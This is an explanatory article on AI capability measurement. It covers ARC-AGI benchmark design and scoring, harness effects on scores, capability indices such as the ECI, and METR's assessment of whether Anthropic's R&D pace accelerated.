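Chollet, who views intelligence as efficient learning, built the ARC-AGI series to test whether a skill carries over to unfamiliar tasks. In the first version, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects and geometry, not language or school knowledge. Each has its own rule, so a memorised solution to one doesn't solve another.

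People find the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles and between them solved every one. AI systems did poorly on them for years. The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best of 913 teams in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles, using a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, the best competition entry reached 53.5% by adjusting the model's weights during the test. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, came out around the same time and made rapid progress on the puzzles.

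ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the older version's grids but combines several rules in one puzzle. A typical task takes a person about 300 seconds, up from 30. More than 400 untrained people took part in the testing, and at least two solved each task. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the series, reported in December 2025 that the best commercial model scored 37.6%. By July 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-5.6 at 92.5%.

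Part of that rise may come from practice on very similar puzzles. Because answers to these puzzles can be checked, a developer can have a model invent new ones, solve them, and train on the correct solutions, millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is a run of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzle files store colours as numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor which number stood for which colour, yet the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", both correct. The model had clearly met ARC puzzles in training. That doesn't show that it had seen the private ones, but a model that has practised thousands of puzzles in one format is no longer facing an unfamiliar task.

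### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to five keys, an undo button and a way to click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one game, the player has to carry a symbol across a map to a matching object, but must first find the places that change the symbol to match. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games are turn-based, so fast reactions don't help.

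The designers first released three games as a trial. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that the winner of the competition that followed scored 12.58% on three hidden games with little more than informed random clicking, taking 255,964 actions. The designers then tightened their rules so that, except on the easy opening levels, random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

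To check that people could play the games, the designers brought 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. They paid each person $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game solved. Ten people tried each game, and a game stayed in the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they played it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game was solved by some people, not that a typical person can solve them all.

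Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games, which it sends to the developers' servers under agreements not to keep the data. It reserves the other 55 for its competition. The scores below are for the semi-private games unless otherwise noted.

### Scoring by number of actions

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, because a system that quickly understands a game will need fewer than one that tries everything. For each level, the designers rank the people who completed it by their number of actions and take someone in the middle as the human baseline. If that person took h actions and the AI takes a, the AI's score for the level is

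S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Suppose the baseline for a level is 30 actions and the AI takes 60. Its score is (30/60)², or 25%. With 150 actions it would get 4%, and at about that point the testers stop the run, since they allow only five times the human median. With 25 actions it would get the maximum of 115%. (The printed formula in *ARC-AGI-3* places the square outside the cap, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115%, as does *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a system for playing the games.)

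Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, up to a total of 21. Suppose the AI matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and never finishes level 5. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) / 21 ≈ 23%

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/21 or 48%, so finishing the early levels quickly can't make up for failing the later ones. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

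A low score can therefore come from slow play as well as failure. A system that finished every level of every game with twice as many actions as the human baseline would score 25%. A score of 100% is well above what an average person achieves, because the baseline for each level leaves out everyone who didn't complete it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

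The rule counts only actions that affect the game, so a model loses no points however much reasoning its developer pays for. The score therefore measures how much experience a system needs, but it is a poor guide to how much computing the system uses.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch, no leading model scored as much as 1%. By November, several scored close to 100%.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
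|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.50% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% | Provider Adapter |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79.26% | Standard |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Provider Adapter |
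| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter lets a model use its developer's own tools for managing memory. ARC Prize doesn't label the harness in its results table. The table lists the Provider Adapter scores for Astra and Fable 5.2, so the scores for Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 probably come from that harness too.

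The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares Astra and Fable 5.2 at the same reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it acts. Astra leads by 2 points with the Provider Adapter, but Fable 5.2 leads by 79.3% to 54.8% with the Standard harness.

Even the Standard harness has changed. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports, and the designers relaxed this within weeks. When they tested Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%, they also rewrote the prompt to invite models to carry notes forward between turns. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that retesting the six earlier models would have cost about $40,000, so their scores still come from the old prompt. Some of them might have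 scored higher with the new prompt, but a line about notes is unlikely to account for much of a rise from 0.5% to 62.7%.

Not every model that does well on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 also does well on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scores 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games. Meta's Muse Spark Open scores 57.5% and 0.42%. Both puzzle scores would have counted as excellent a year earlier. Either the games require abilities that the puzzles don't, such as exploring and remembering, or some of the models' skill at puzzles came from practice on puzzles.

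### What earlier models got wrong and Astra got right

The foundation records every move, so it can look for the causes of a failure. In May it reviewed 160 replays of games played by GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. A person wrote out the right strategy for each game, AI coding agents compared the models' reasoning with it, and people then checked the findings. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures.

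The most frequent failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In a game about dipping a bucket in paint, Opus 4.7 had found by its sixth step that one key turned the bucket and another dipped it. It never combined these actions into a plan to turn the bucket the right way and then dip it, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated the game about carrying a symbol as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted its actions testing rules that didn't apply.

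A model could also complete a level without understanding the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that clicking teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered. Counting only completed levels would have overstated how well it understood the game.

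GPT-6 Astra wrote down its understanding of each game as rules. In its notes, it invented a shorthand for object positions, the effect of each control and the remaining steps. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms in a particular order. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that other models had done similar things, but Astra's notes were unusually precise and compact. In July, Opus 5 had already turned some games into algebra and written equations for reflections.

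With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The designers found that once a leading model has grasped a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. This surprised them, because they had expected that an AI might finish the games but would need far more exploration than a person. However, Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the people in the test centre cost about $13 per game before bonuses.

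### One model, two harnesses

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, although the weights were the same. The scores differ because of what each setup lets the model remember.

OpenAI had run into the problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored far lower than the company expected. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had access to its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, about 40 frames reach that limit, and some games take hundreds of moves.

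OpenAI changed both. It kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and had the model summarise the record when it grew too long (called compaction). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. The Provider Adapter handles Astra's reasoning and record in the same way.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
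| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly matters with the Provider Adapter but matters a great deal with the Standard harness, presumably because a model that has lost its earlier reasoning has to redo it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the gap between 98.4% and 99.9% may be due to chance.

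The Standard harness measures how well a model plays when it must decide for itself what to write down and keeps only those notes from one move to the next. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, and it uses this harness to compare models from different companies. The Provider Adapter measures how well the model plays with memory tools that its developer built and makes available to paying customers. This score is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use the model.

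When developers bring their own software, or harness, much of the skill can be in the harness and fail to carry over to other games. Before the launch, the foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. With one from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *Schema* (2026) had more success with a harness that makes the model write a program simulating each game and check the program's predictions against what happens. With it, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cleared all 25 public games, compared with 14 and 15 in ordinary coding harnesses. But a perfect score on the public games can mean little, as the foundation showed by releasing a harness that gets 100% just by replaying human moves.

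Chollet rejects software that was made for this benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that are available to all customers, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. Retained reasoning and compaction meet these conditions. According to the same article, Opus 5 may have had an unfair advantage in July, because Anthropic's interface may already have offered features that the interface used for Sol lacked. The gap between 7.78% and 30.16% may therefore overstate how much better Opus 5 was.

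The most widely repeated comparison in September, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, used scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage made this mistake. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

### Memory, practice or broader ability

The rise may have happened because models became better at learning unfamiliar tasks in general, because developers trained them on similar games, or because the models had better tools for remembering what they had already worked out.

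Memory accounts for the 37 points between Astra's two best scores and for the 25 points that Sol gained on the public games. *DiG-bench* (2026) also suggests that the early scores understated what models could work out. It rebuilt five of the public games as short pieces of text, keeping the logic as close as possible. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level, after scoring 0.40% on the official games. Some of its trouble with the official games must have come from reading and keeping track of thousands of coloured cells, although the conversion also removed some spatial reasoning that was part of the puzzle.

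But better memory tools can't explain the whole rise. Sol's and Astra's scores differ by 55 points in the Standard harness, where neither had such tools. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol reached 38.3% and Astra more than 96% at every setting. This comparison is rough, because Sol played the public games and Astra the semi-private ones, but the choice of games probably doesn't explain such a wide gap.

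Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. The format has been public since the 2025 preview, and wins can be verified, so a developer could use reinforcement learning to train a model on many similar games without access to the private ones. *Schema* notes that models whose training data ended before the benchmark's release scored at most 30% in the official harness. Those scores didn't require training on the released games, but developers could have built similar games from the preview.

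The best evidence of a narrower gain comes from tests of Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games run by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder reports the results in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre.

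Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that one bad result may be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, although it was far behind overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall. A single game does prove little, but Kamradt's reply doesn't explain why the gain was so much larger on the famous benchmark than on the private one. Anthropic hasn't said what caused it.

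Two facts support the case for broader ability. The designers made each private game different from the others and from existing video games, and Astra used about half as many actions as people did. A system that had merely learned a strong search routine would waste actions on exploration. Astra's results on other tests are less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and leading results in software and science. But TNW reports that Astra's overall score in Artificial Analysis's launch-week tests was the same as its predecessor's.

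Practice on games can also improve a model's broader ability. *Witness* (2026), a paper on hidden-rule puzzle games, cites several studies in which training on games improved models' results on other kinds of benchmark. Practice on ARC-like games is a problem only if it makes a model better at games that look like ARC-AGI-3 but not at unfamiliar tasks in general, and we can't tell from the published scores whether that is the case.

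ARC Prize itself takes a middle position, calling Astra's results "meaningful progress towards generalization" but adding that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. It also lists the test's limits: the games have a narrow format, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every game has fixed rules and a definite goal. Few real tasks are like that. A person starting a new job, for example, has to deal with colleagues who change their minds and goals that nobody has fully worked out.

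### Tests that could separate the explanations

The most informative test would use new games in a different format, kept within the testing team until the developers finished training the models. These could be games of chance, games in which other players react, or games played entirely in text. The testers would run Sol and Astra on the same games, each with and without retained reasoning. If Astra led by a wide margin in both conditions, broader ability would be the best explanation. If its lead shrank to a few points, that would suggest that much of its skill was specific to ARC-like games. And if Sol almost caught up once it could keep its reasoning, memory would explain more of the gap than the current results suggest.

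It would also help to separate new combinations of known rules from entirely new rules, as *Witness* does with games it holds back from training. A model could do well on the combinations and fail on the new rules, and a single average would hide the difference. Kamradt likewise says that judging how broad a gain is requires detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks.

There is little evidence of this kind so far. OpenAI points to a session in which Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the end of Sol's training data. The format is quite unlike ARC-AGI-3, but this is a single success in a sequel to a well-known game, and Sol's training data would have included a great deal about the original. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) found near-perfect results on the 25 public games. However, it cautions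 that the models may have been trained on those games, even with the names removed, and calls for tests on hidden games and other kinds of interactive task.

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played the public games and compared them with 250 published runs by AI systems. It recommends games that violate familiar assumptions and require players to gather evidence over a long stretch and recover from mistakes. Such games would target an error that ruined many of the May runs, in which models mistook other games for Breakout or Tetris.

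A new test format becomes familiar over time. ARC Prize plans a new version about once a year, partly because the private tasks may slowly leak. It watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of leaks, but that gap is hard to interpret because ARC Prize describes the public games as the easier set in its technical paper and the harder set in its testing policy. Ning expects developers to train for ARC-AGI-3 first and for less familiar kinds of game later, as they did with coding benchmarks. The best evidence about unfamiliar tasks therefore comes from the earliest scores, from models that finished training before the format became public.

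## Combining many benchmarks to see whether general ability rose

Preparing a model for forty tests in unrelated subjects takes far more work than preparing it for one famous test, so if all forty scores rise together, that is stronger evidence that the model has become more capable. Leaked questions and wrong answer keys also matter less, because they distort each benchmark differently and the errors partly cancel out.

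An average doesn't show whether a model improved on every test or only one, though. Suppose a model takes ten tests, and training for one of them raises that score by 20 points while the other nine stay the same. The average rises by 2 points, exactly as it would if every score had risen by 2. Only a rise on every test suggests broader ability, so a reader needs the separate scores as well. The tests also have to cover different kinds of tasks, because scores on ten math benchmarks may all rise just because the developer trained the model on more math.

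Averaging is also difficult in practice because models are rarely tested on the same benchmarks. Nobody runs an old model on every new benchmark, and new models score near the maximum on the old ones. A capability index avoids this problem by statistically estimating one number per model from its scores on many benchmarks.

### How an index puts different tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a method that Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They model the score of model m on benchmark b as

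score(m, b) = σ(a_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The steepness, a, determines how quickly scores rise as ability grows. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps every score between 0% and 100%.

On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With 2 more units of ability it scores 88%, and with another 2 it scores 98%. The two increases in ability are equal, but the first adds 38 points and the second only 10. Slower score gains near the top of a benchmark therefore don't prove that progress has slowed.

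The formula also lets us compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose an old model took only an easy test and scored 50%, while a new model took only a hard one and scored 73%. A third model took both and scored 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. If both tests have a steepness of 1, the third model is 2 units above the easy test and 1 unit below the hard one, so the hard test is 3 units above the easy one. The old model is level with the easy test and the new model is 1 unit above the hard test, so the new model is 4 units above the old one.

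A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that together bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero, so they set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning.

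On this scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, o1 2.28 and GPT-5 2.65. The public ECI rescales these numbers so that GPT-5 scores 150. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, a model's ability number alone accounts for an average of 81% of the variation between models. That is a good fit for a simple formula, although it was fitted to those same scores.

Claude models scored higher than their overall ability predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, but several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. The model that leads the index can therefore be the wrong choice for a particular job.

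### Ability or size

A single number can summarize a model's scores on many tests because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. This may be because those models share a general ability, or simply because they are bigger. Kearns (2025) tried to separate ability from size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 4,395 models from a public leaderboard. All had answered 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, whose tasks include detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them.

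Kearns began with factor analysis, the method psychologists use to look for general intelligence behind human test results. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the 19 sets had in common. It correlated with the number of weights in each model, although size was not an input to the analysis. Kearns concludes that the factor is largely a stand-in for size.

In Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, an AI model's size influences five separate abilities, which produce its scores. An AI model can be better or worse at something than its size predicts, and each score can contain measurement error. In the fitted version, the ability to do simple counting and parsing appears even in fairly small AI models. The ability to handle sarcasm and judge causes requires a larger one, and the ability to follow many steps appears mostly in the largest.

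That picture is more informative than a single number, but the evidence for it is modest. Kearns hid one set of questions at a time and predicted how the top fifth of models would score on it. The structured model beat a standard method on 12 of the 19 sets, with an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the standard method. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from one set.

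A factor that tracks model size may still reflect ability, since bigger models can generally do more. When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between the sets fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Models of the same size must therefore differ in something else that helps on many tests. Comparing a new model with older ones of the same size would help show whether it improved through a better method rather than more scale, but the developers of leading commercial models seldom publish model sizes.

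### Giving every model the same practice

Models also differ in how much they have practised the kind of question on a test. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt and his colleagues try to remove this difference by training every model on the same practice material before testing it, an approach they call train-before-test.

Wang and Heckel (2026) report in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that related benchmarks often ranked the same models in quite different orders, but agreed much better after the models had the shared practice. Apparent gaps between newer and older models also disappeared, so some of what had looked like progress was familiarity with the task.

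But the results depend on the practice material. Wang and Heckel gave one small model 1,000 practice examples from each of several collections, and its score on a math benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Suitable material may not even exist. For example, the practice set that comes with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, consists largely of reading-comprehension questions.

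Wang and Heckel's version needs only one question with a known answer. They first train the model on that question with reinforcement learning. The model then attempts each of the benchmark's other questions many times, and the training rewards whichever answer it gives most often, without using the answer key. Because this trains the model on the benchmark's own questions, Wang and Heckel also split a test in half and trained the models on only one half. The models scored almost as well on the other half.

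With this practice, the rankings on two math benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, became much more consistent. Wang and Heckel also compared a 7-billion-weight math model with versions that other researchers had trained further to reason better. Those versions had beaten the original by an average of 27 points, but the gap almost vanished once every model had received this practice. Models trained on the answers of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, however, kept a lead.

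Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. The practice is itself training, so it may have taught the original model to reason rather than shown that it already could, though the model can't have learned much new knowledge from one answer and its own guesses. A bigger limitation is that these were small, open models. The practice changes a model's weights, which outsiders can't do with most commercial models, so we can't tell from these results how much of the recent progress at the leading companies would remain after the same practice.

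### Using the slope to detect a change of pace

An index can also show whether progress is speeding up. The analyst plots each record-setting model's ability against its release date and fits two straight lines that meet at a break. The ratio of their slopes shows how much the pace changed. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best-fitting break is in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, so progress became 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar acceleration of 90% and notes that the speedup roughly coincides with the arrival of models trained to reason at length.

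Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true pace of progress. When the pace doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when the pace stayed the same, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Suppose the pace doubles in 25 of 100 periods and the method detects every case. It would also produce about 28 false alarms in the other 75 periods, so more than half of its alarms would be wrong. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation.

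A single model can make it look as if the trend has changed. On AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, a line through the company's leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, a lead of about five months. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists explanations that don't involve a lasting change. The result could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after lagging on the ECI. The company may also have made an unusually large increase in computing power, which it can't repeat at the same rate.

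### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether the pace of R&D really changed and whether AI was the cause. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR and that METR takes no payment for such work. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

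The estimates below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and compare the pace since October 2025 with the pace before.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
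| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

All of these figures are above 1, so the evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up is fairly good. The evidence that it doubled is weaker, because the confidence interval covers only chance variation within one analysis, and the choice of analysis matters at least as much. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

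Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one could argue from the public models alone for a single jump at Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The newer internal models make that view hard to defend, and including them raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders can't test those models, so they must rely on METR's account of data Anthropic supplied.

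METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. Ruling out compute makes AI's help a more plausible cause, though better ideas from human researchers could also speed up progress.

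Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, checks whether the attribution is plausible. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress depends on computing power for experiments and training as well as on researchers' work, so AI would have to speed up that work far more than twofold to double the overall pace. Under simple assumptions, Cotra estimates that the speedup would have to be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds up their work about twelvefold. The agreement is interesting but weak support, because Cotra's assumptions could easily give a much higher or lower figure, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

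Readers can't check the attribution because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that important evidence was missing. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Unlike the figure of 1.9, which has a published method and interval, the figure of 80% is the judgement of people who saw the data.

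The result matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra explains, sets a threshold that is crossed when overall capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

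### Comparing the index with a measure that needs no benchmarks

A month later, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compared AECI with pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means it predicts better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies set shared limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

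Measuring loss doesn't require choosing a set of exam questions, but it doesn't capture what a model learns in the later reinforcement learning stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's article, gives examples from OpenAI's models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

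GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their index scores differ by 22 points, which is more than a year and a half of progress at Anthropic's earlier rate. GPT-4.5 is the best of the four at predicting text but scores 12 points below o3. Three Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, also had similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

Kaplan treats these cases as a weakness of loss, which they are when loss is used to set limits. But they may also reveal a weakness of the index. Both reinforcement learning and benchmarks favour verifiable tasks, so part of the 22 points may be skill that doesn't extend to work with no clear right answer. If a new model improves on both loss and the index, at least some of the gain doesn't depend on the choice of benchmarks. However, oaoage reports that companies can shift their loss figures by changing how they organise training or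 format the evaluation, and that each company measures loss with its own code, so only the trends are comparable between companies.

### The dispute over units

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that the points on a capability index, unlike a thermometer's degrees, are not equal steps. The essay accepts that an index can usually put models in the right order. It objects to claims about how much better a model is, or how fast models are improving, because the size of each step depends on the curve that the statisticians chose.

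In the earlier example, the steps from 50% to 88% and from 88% to 98% are equal on the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses. On the S-curve of the normal distribution, another common choice, the steps are 1.18 and 0.92 units, so the second is 22% smaller. The same three scores therefore show steady progress on the first curve but a slowdown on the second, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which curve is right.

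According to the essay, the choice of curve is a fairly minor problem, since replacing ECI scores with simple ranks gives a similar picture. The essay's larger concern is that the benchmarks change along with the models. From 2024 onwards, researchers released many tests of math, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills developers were then training their models on. Adding these tests gives those skills more weight in the index, so models that are good at them appear to improve faster. The newer benchmarks are also about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones on average, which is consistent with this explanation.

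If this is right, some or all of the 2024 acceleration comes from how ability was measured. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics. The exception was WeirdML, a single benchmark whose make-up can't shift over time as the index's can. That fits the essay's account, but one benchmark is weak evidence, and the essay calls its own case "far from conclusive". Analysts could test the idea by recalculating the index with a fixed set of varied benchmarks and with several different curves. An acceleration that appeared every time would be much more convincing.

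Ho and colleagues grant that a score of 3 has no obvious meaning, and they suggest using familiar models as a yardstick. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.05 units, so o1-mini, at 2.16, was about half a jump above GPT-4. This makes the numbers easier to picture, but it doesn't make each unit an equal step in ability. Unequal units may not matter for ordinary comparisons, but they matter a good deal for a safety threshold of "twice as fast", because a ratio of slopes is meaningful only if the units are equal.

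### Choosing the benchmarks and training for all of them

The index doesn't measure abilities that its benchmarks leave out. Ho and colleagues say their set probably leans towards math and reasoning, and that benchmarks in general are far from covering all economically useful work. METR limits its claim about Anthropic to "well-specified tasks" for a similar reason. An index built from forty easily graded tests can rise quickly even if models get no better at running a project or judging an essay.

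The weighting can also be arbitrary. The ECI treats each benchmark as one item, so splitting a coding test into two halves would roughly double its influence without adding any questions. Publishers could show how much this matters by recalculating the index, leaving out one subject at a time. If a new model's lead disappears without the coding tests, the lead shows only that the model is better at coding.

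When a company trains for the whole set of benchmarks, the training is harder to detect because all the scores rise together. You can check for it by comparing the model's score on a private test with the score the formula predicts. Suppose the public benchmarks give a new model an ability of 3.0. On a private test with a difficulty of 2.0 and a steepness of 1, it should score 73%. If it scores 60%, its ability on that test is about 2.4. The shortfall of 0.6 units is more than a year of progress at the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured for leading models.

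One such result might only mean that the model is weak in that subject. Testers would need several private benchmarks in different subjects and would have to check whether older models fall short by as much. They would also need tests that are still hard enough for the best systems, and such tests are becoming scarce. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

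## Measuring whether a system learns from experience

Most benchmarks restart the model for every question, so a capability index can rise for years even if none of the models it covers learn anything while in use. To measure continual learning, a tester needs a series of tasks in which earlier ones can help with later ones. The tester also needs to compare the system with a copy that forgets everything between tasks.

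### Four ways to keep experience

Suppose an AI agent orders stock for a furniture shop. On Monday it finds out that one supplier's prices exclude tax, and it will need that fact again on Friday.

One option is to use a long context and keep the whole record of the week in the model's input. This works until the record outgrows the input limit or the session ends.

The agent can also keep notes. It writes a line about the supplier to a file, and the harness adds the file to the input of each new session, but anything the agent doesn't write down is lost. GPT-6 Astra kept compact notes like this during the ARC-AGI-3 games.

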